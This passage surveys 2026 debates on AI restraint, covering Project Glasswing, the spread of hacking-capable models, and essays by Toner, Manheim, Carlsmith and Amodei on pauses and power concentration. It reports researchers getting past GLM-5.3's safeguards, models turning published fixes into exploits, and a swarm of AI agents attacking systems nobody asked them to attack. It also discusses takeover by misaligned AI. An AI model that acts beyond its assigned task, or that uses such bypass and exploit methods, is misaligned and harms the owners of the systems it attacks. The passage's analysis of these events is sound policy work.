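Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation agree with her more than they admit. When she presses them, they often turn out to be at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists, and to want a delay of only a year or two. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and are then puzzled when other people think they want permanent controls.

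### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic did something close to what Toner had described a year earlier. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did not release Fable 5's parameters, so it could still monitor, change or withdraw the model.

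Anthropic could not control how long the buffer would last. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed publishing the model's parameters for two weeks because of its hacking ability. This delay was also precautionary friction, but it was much shorter than 6 to 18 months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's had "now arrived". They used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they had some interest in this conclusion.

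Anthropic's staff suggested that the buffer lasted less than five months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is slightly before Mythos Preview, so open-weight models may have fully matched Mythos Preview later than Anthropic's staff suggested.

Other tests also suggest that open models trail the frontier by months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested earlier open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute considers the evidence from them weaker.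 Running GLM-5.2 through an attack cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for a closed model that got equally far. Toner had spoken of a couple of years passing before a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster can run on a gaming chip, but attackers who can rent computers don't have to wait that long.

The buffer also seems to have started late. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anyone planning by the old trend would have expected such a model around November, after GLM-5.3 came out. Preparation was slow even after the warning. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were holding it up.

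It is hard to say how much Glasswing protected people, because finding a flaw does not fix it and a fix protects only the users who have received it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what each fix was for and built a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it. If prices follow Epoch AI's trend, the same attack will cost about $77 by autumn 2027. A campaign to fix thousands of flaws also gives attackers thousands of published fixes to work from, so defenders need to deliver updates faster as well as write more of them.

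In October 2026, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little had changed after GLM-5.3 came out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this, but said he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He noted that the trouble had so far affected only those running large digital products, and that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to plant a web page for victims to visit.

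His inference from autumn back to April has a weakness, because defenders had spent the intervening months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and their work may partly explain why September was quiet. There is no way to know how the year would have gone without Glasswing. But both explanations favour Toner's approach over a strict nonproliferation policy, because a capability that Anthropic kept from the public in April was available for download by the end of the summer. They give less support to her hope that society will make good use of the time before a capability becomes widely available.

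### Resilience without extraordinary powers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary action by government. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

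Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it could work because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, so a government that insisted on nonproliferation would have to restrict chips, then open models, then public access to closed models, and perhaps the movements of researchers. They ask anyone who supports the first restrictions to say where the restrictions should stop.

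Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on resilience. Hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies need help to test their own defences, and payments to researchers who report flaws should extend well beyond the tech industry. Governments can protect against biological weapons by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient, and they accept that a short delay can help defenders. Toner's views are close to theirs on all of this.

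One of their historical examples is weaker than it looks. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. They were free to everyone, and they helped defenders more than attackers. But an expert still has to turn the flaw into an attack. If Ho is right, Mythos Preview's clearest advance was at that step, so the precedent covers only finding flaws, which is the less worrying part of the problem.

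Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires Congress to pass laws and find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to act, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Toner finds the large number of actors hopeful, because managing misuse need not depend on a single feat of international coordination. But it is also a reason to expect delays, and a five-month buffer leaves little room for them.

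Toner is less sure than they are that AI will stay normal. She told 80,000 Hours that she did not yet know whether it would remain a tool or become something with its own aims, and that armies would have strong reasons to let it make decisions for the sake of speed. In her April essay, she excluded AI takeover from the argument for buffers. She wrote that people have long experience of adapting to new weapons held by other people, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

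## Replies from the safety community

Some of the people Toner was criticising liked her essay. BlueDot Impact uses it in its AI safety courses. Three weeks after it appeared, *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue* (Lizka, 2025) quoted it at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lizka saw a reason for better people to seek influence, since some powerful people are dangerously irresponsible, but also thought that power corrupts and that people overrate how well they would use it. Lizka had moved towards the second view, partly after seeing people seek influence for altruistic reasons and then not use it as they had said they would. Lizka favours experimentation, opposes anything that would permanently prevent it, and predicts that any long-term scheme of government proposed today "will be trash". Lizka still wants some boundaries, since a society that permits everything may also make way for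 the next Stalin.

### Manheim on stable rules

David Manheim's reply, *The Fragility of Naive Dynamism*, is more critical. He argues that dynamism needs a predictable world, and that very fast technological change makes the world unpredictable. He still calls Toner's essay excellent and agrees that Bostrom's urn and the preference for fewer AI companies are stasist. He also thinks it would generally be good for today's society to move toward the libertarian ideal.

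He starts from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, so each does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. When the same players meet repeatedly, even simple strategies can sustain cooperation. All of this takes time, and it works only if the players know which game they are in.

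Manheim distinguishes probability from uncertainty. Someone who rolls a die doesn't know the result but knows the odds and can plan around them. Under uncertainty, people don't know the odds or even what they stand to win or lose. He thinks rapid technological change moves societies from known odds to uncertainty. For most of history, weapons usually grew deadlier over decades or centuries, so states had time to adjust. Before the First World War, deadlier weapons and fragile alliances led governments to blunder into a war on a scale nobody had seen.

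Rapid change is a problem for two of Postrel's five rules in particular. People can't make lasting, enforceable promises if the things they are promising about keep changing. Nor can they build competing sets of detailed rules within a broad framework without time to write and test them. In support, Manheim cites Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which argued that accelerating change disorients people and can destabilise a society that does not manage it. He also points out that freedom for AI companies may conflict with dynamism for everybody else, because other people suffer some of the bad effects of what the companies invent.

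Manheim distinguishes building things from transforming the rules by which people live, and he does not conclude that everything should slow down. Adding housing, energy and transport capacity changes society in fairly predictable ways, and he would remove many of the obstacles to it. AI and bioengineering may change many things at once. He argues that people who lump the two kinds of change together end up either supporting every invention or resisting every one.

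He also replaces the urn, which he thinks wrongly suggests one actor drawing one ball at a time, with a space of many dimensions. Each point in the space is a possible state of technology, and many people push civilisation around in it at once. Most inventions hardly alter its course. Some open up several very different paths. Machine vision, for example, makes a stable surveillance state possible but not inevitable. A few regions lead to a fixed point, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship, where dynamism ends.

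He calls the important regions "chaotic attractors". In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards and then stays near. In a chaotic attractor, the movement never settles and is very hard to predict. The term describes a civilisation's path better than where it ends up, since extinction is not chaotic. The picture still improves on the urn in one respect, because it accounts for speed. A civilisation that moves slowly has more chance to notice where it is heading.

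The distinction between building and transforming is harder to use. Manheim's favourite example of an unforeseen effect is the car, which let young people meet out of sight of their neighbours and which he credits with helping to bring about the sexual revolution. But anyone sorting inventions in 1910 would surely have classed the car as transport, along with roads and railways. Manheim admits that the line is not sharp. If people can draw it only afterwards, though, they can't use it to decide which inventions to treat with special caution, and Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge suggests that no committee would do much better.

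His point about speed is more persuasive, and Project Glasswing offers it some support. Its buffer of perhaps five months left very little time to write one standard, let alone several competing ones. A dynamist could answer that Postrel wants a few broad rules because detailed ones go out of date. Contract law, for example, has outlived many technologies. That answer is good where a court can correct mistakes later, but not where the first serious mistake is permanent.

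Manheim wants stronger social norms instead of better planning. He says that building AI smarter than humans should require "collective buy-in", so that the least cautious people cannot decide it alone. He does not say who would make the decision or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Norms may restrain a researcher who cares what colleagues think, but a company or government that expects to gain enormous power may need stronger pressure, and somebody would need the authority to apply it.

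### Restraint within one country

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, addresses that difficulty in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for slowing, stopping or steering AI development to gain time for safety work. He was speaking for himself and was not replying to Toner. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that if developers build dangerous systems before they know how to control them, humanity may die or lose power. In his view, someone who accepts that developers could build such systems too early but rejects all restraint is, in effect, planning to die if they do.

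Carlsmith then asks how much delay would be worthwhile if everyone could stop and restart at will. He supposes that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end ordinary death and every other threat to civilisation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. Delay is therefore worthwhile while each year of it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts civilisation's survival or the lives of people alive today. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk that much each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

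The same calculation also counts against some supporters of restraint. If the risk from AI is already 1 per cent, ten years of delay can reduce it by at most 1 percentage point in total, while other dangers continue. Carlsmith criticises advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development may resume. His approach allows for learning, since the decision to continue depends on what each further year of research achieves.

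Within one country, he thinks a regulator could impose restraint without controlling AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them and the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs without making them. Several AI companies could keep competing without sharing their methods with one another. Before taking a dangerous step, each company would give the regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe enough, and could not legally proceed without approval.

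Carlsmith's regulator leaves AI development to several organizations, so it need not produce the single project Toner fears. But it is a licensing regime, which she gave as an example of stasis, and a developer with an unusual idea would have to convince the officials before trying it. The aviation comparison also raises doubts about competition. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. The cost of designing a jet explains much of this, but the cost of proving it safe may also contribute.

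Carlsmith says the power to stop a technology is already "baked in", since governments regulate new technologies all the time. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 supports his claim, but it also shows why his regulator would need published standards.

### Restraint between rivals

Approving AI is much harder to separate from controlling it when the developers are rival states. Carlsmith imagines the United States taking a safety case to an international body. The inspectors would need to see how the new system worked, and if some of them were Chinese or secretly working for China, the United States would expect China to learn the methods behind it at once. Any secret project could then use them. The United States could share its methods openly, but would give up its lead. The parties could also ban all further development, but would then have no way to approve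 a system that was safe.

He thinks people exaggerate how strongly the incentives favour a race. In one of his examples, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to the country and a world it leads is worth 1. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world. Holding back is therefore better if the shared world is worth more than about 0.56. This is Manheim's stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does.

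The teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, had no option to hold back together. If Carlsmith's numbers are roughly right, a treaty would need less enforcement, because no party would gain by breaking it first. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

Cheating would still be possible, and better algorithms would make it easier. According to a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a secret project with 10 per cent of the leader's computing power would catch up in about 27 months, because the requirement falls to a tenth after about 3.3 halvings. A project with only 1 per cent would need about 53 months.

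| Halving time | Catch-up time with 10 per cent of the leader's computing power |
|---|---|
| 5 months (low end of the 2024 estimate) | about 17 months |
| 8 months (central estimate) | about 27 months |
| 14 months (high end) | about 47 months |

Every time the secret project doubles its supply of chips, it saves another halving period, so if inspectors miss one large data centre, the pause could be 8 months shorter. A pause might also slow research, because researchers need many chips to test new algorithms, but AI systems can now do some of this work. Epoch AI's newer figure for falling costs can't replace the 2024 one, because it covers only the cost of using models.

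METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. If the halving time also fell by half, to 4 months, the project with 10 per cent would need about 13 months. However, METR did not measure the halving time, and a secret project would probably have weaker AI to help it than Anthropic does. The finding better supports Manheim's argument, since institutions that must keep up with Anthropic have about half as long to respond to each advance.

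Governments would have to watch researchers as well as data centres to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms. Carlsmith calls the surveillance this would take "extremely scary", more so than anything needed to monitor chips. He therefore puts his hopes in controls on computing power, which he thinks a large coalition of countries could maintain for at least a few years. Toner had found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, wanted a delay of only a year or two. She and Carlsmith may therefore not disagree much about the length of a pause.

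His most prominent worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. States that can't trust an inspector may prefer to merge their work into one international project, or one country may use military supremacy to impose limits on the rest. Either way, the same people would decide what was safe and control the most powerful AI. He suggests splitting oversight between independent bodies and making their powers expire. He also points out that an unrestrained race can concentrate power too, and that a pause might give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances.

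### How likely is a takeover by a few people?

Worry about concentrated power has become common within the safety community. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, *Extreme power concentration* (2025). She notes that power is already unequal but still widely spread, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. She warns that advanced AI could change this.

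*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and its ranges are wide, so it is best read as one informed person's judgement.

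Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see the threat and stop it.

This supports both Carlsmith's case for a regulator and Toner's suspicion of a single national project. A government that can stop a company protects against that company's chief executive, but a government that works closely with one developer is already partway along one of the two most dangerous routes. Carlsmith acknowledges that a pause that only democracies observed could open up the other route by letting an autocracy get ahead.

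An invented example shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive and has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the risk of rule by a few people is 23 per cent, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.8 × 0.77, or about 62 per cent. Restraint that halved the risk of misalignment to 10 per cent would still be worth having unless it raised the risk of rule by a few to about 32 per cent. This calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute, since a dictatorship might eventually end. Even so, a supporter of restraint has to estimate how much power a particular scheme would concentrate, and an opponent has to estimate how much safer it would make AI.

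### The slowdown proposed in September 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies called for restraint after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period on Saturday 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that several leaders said development needed to slow down, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk.

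Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for "pacing" AI development, by which he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check, without halting training. He gave two reasons. AI was now speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the pause that some people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Now he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

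His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

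That first step fits what Toner wants, since it helps outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises and leaves other developers free to try something else. The second is more troubling from her point of view because the leading companies would help decide how fast the technology may advance. Amodei presents it as an advantage that they would do this without sacrificing their commercial position or America's lead. He admits that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product usually have to worry about antitrust law, which exists to prevent such arrangements. A speed limit set by law, with exemptions for small developers, would be less likely to protect the leaders than one they negotiated among themselves.

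In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed its five principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, which is close to Toner's point about dark grey balls. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

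It is unclear how much anyone has slowed down. Huamani and Chan named competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea within days. By the end of September, rahulxyz (2026) was complaining in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies had since released models that beat their own earlier results. These releases make it hard for outsiders to distinguish a paced company from one going as fast as it can, though they don't prove bad faith, because Amodei had never promised to stop training. METR's assessment shows why embedded evaluators may only partly solve this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up.
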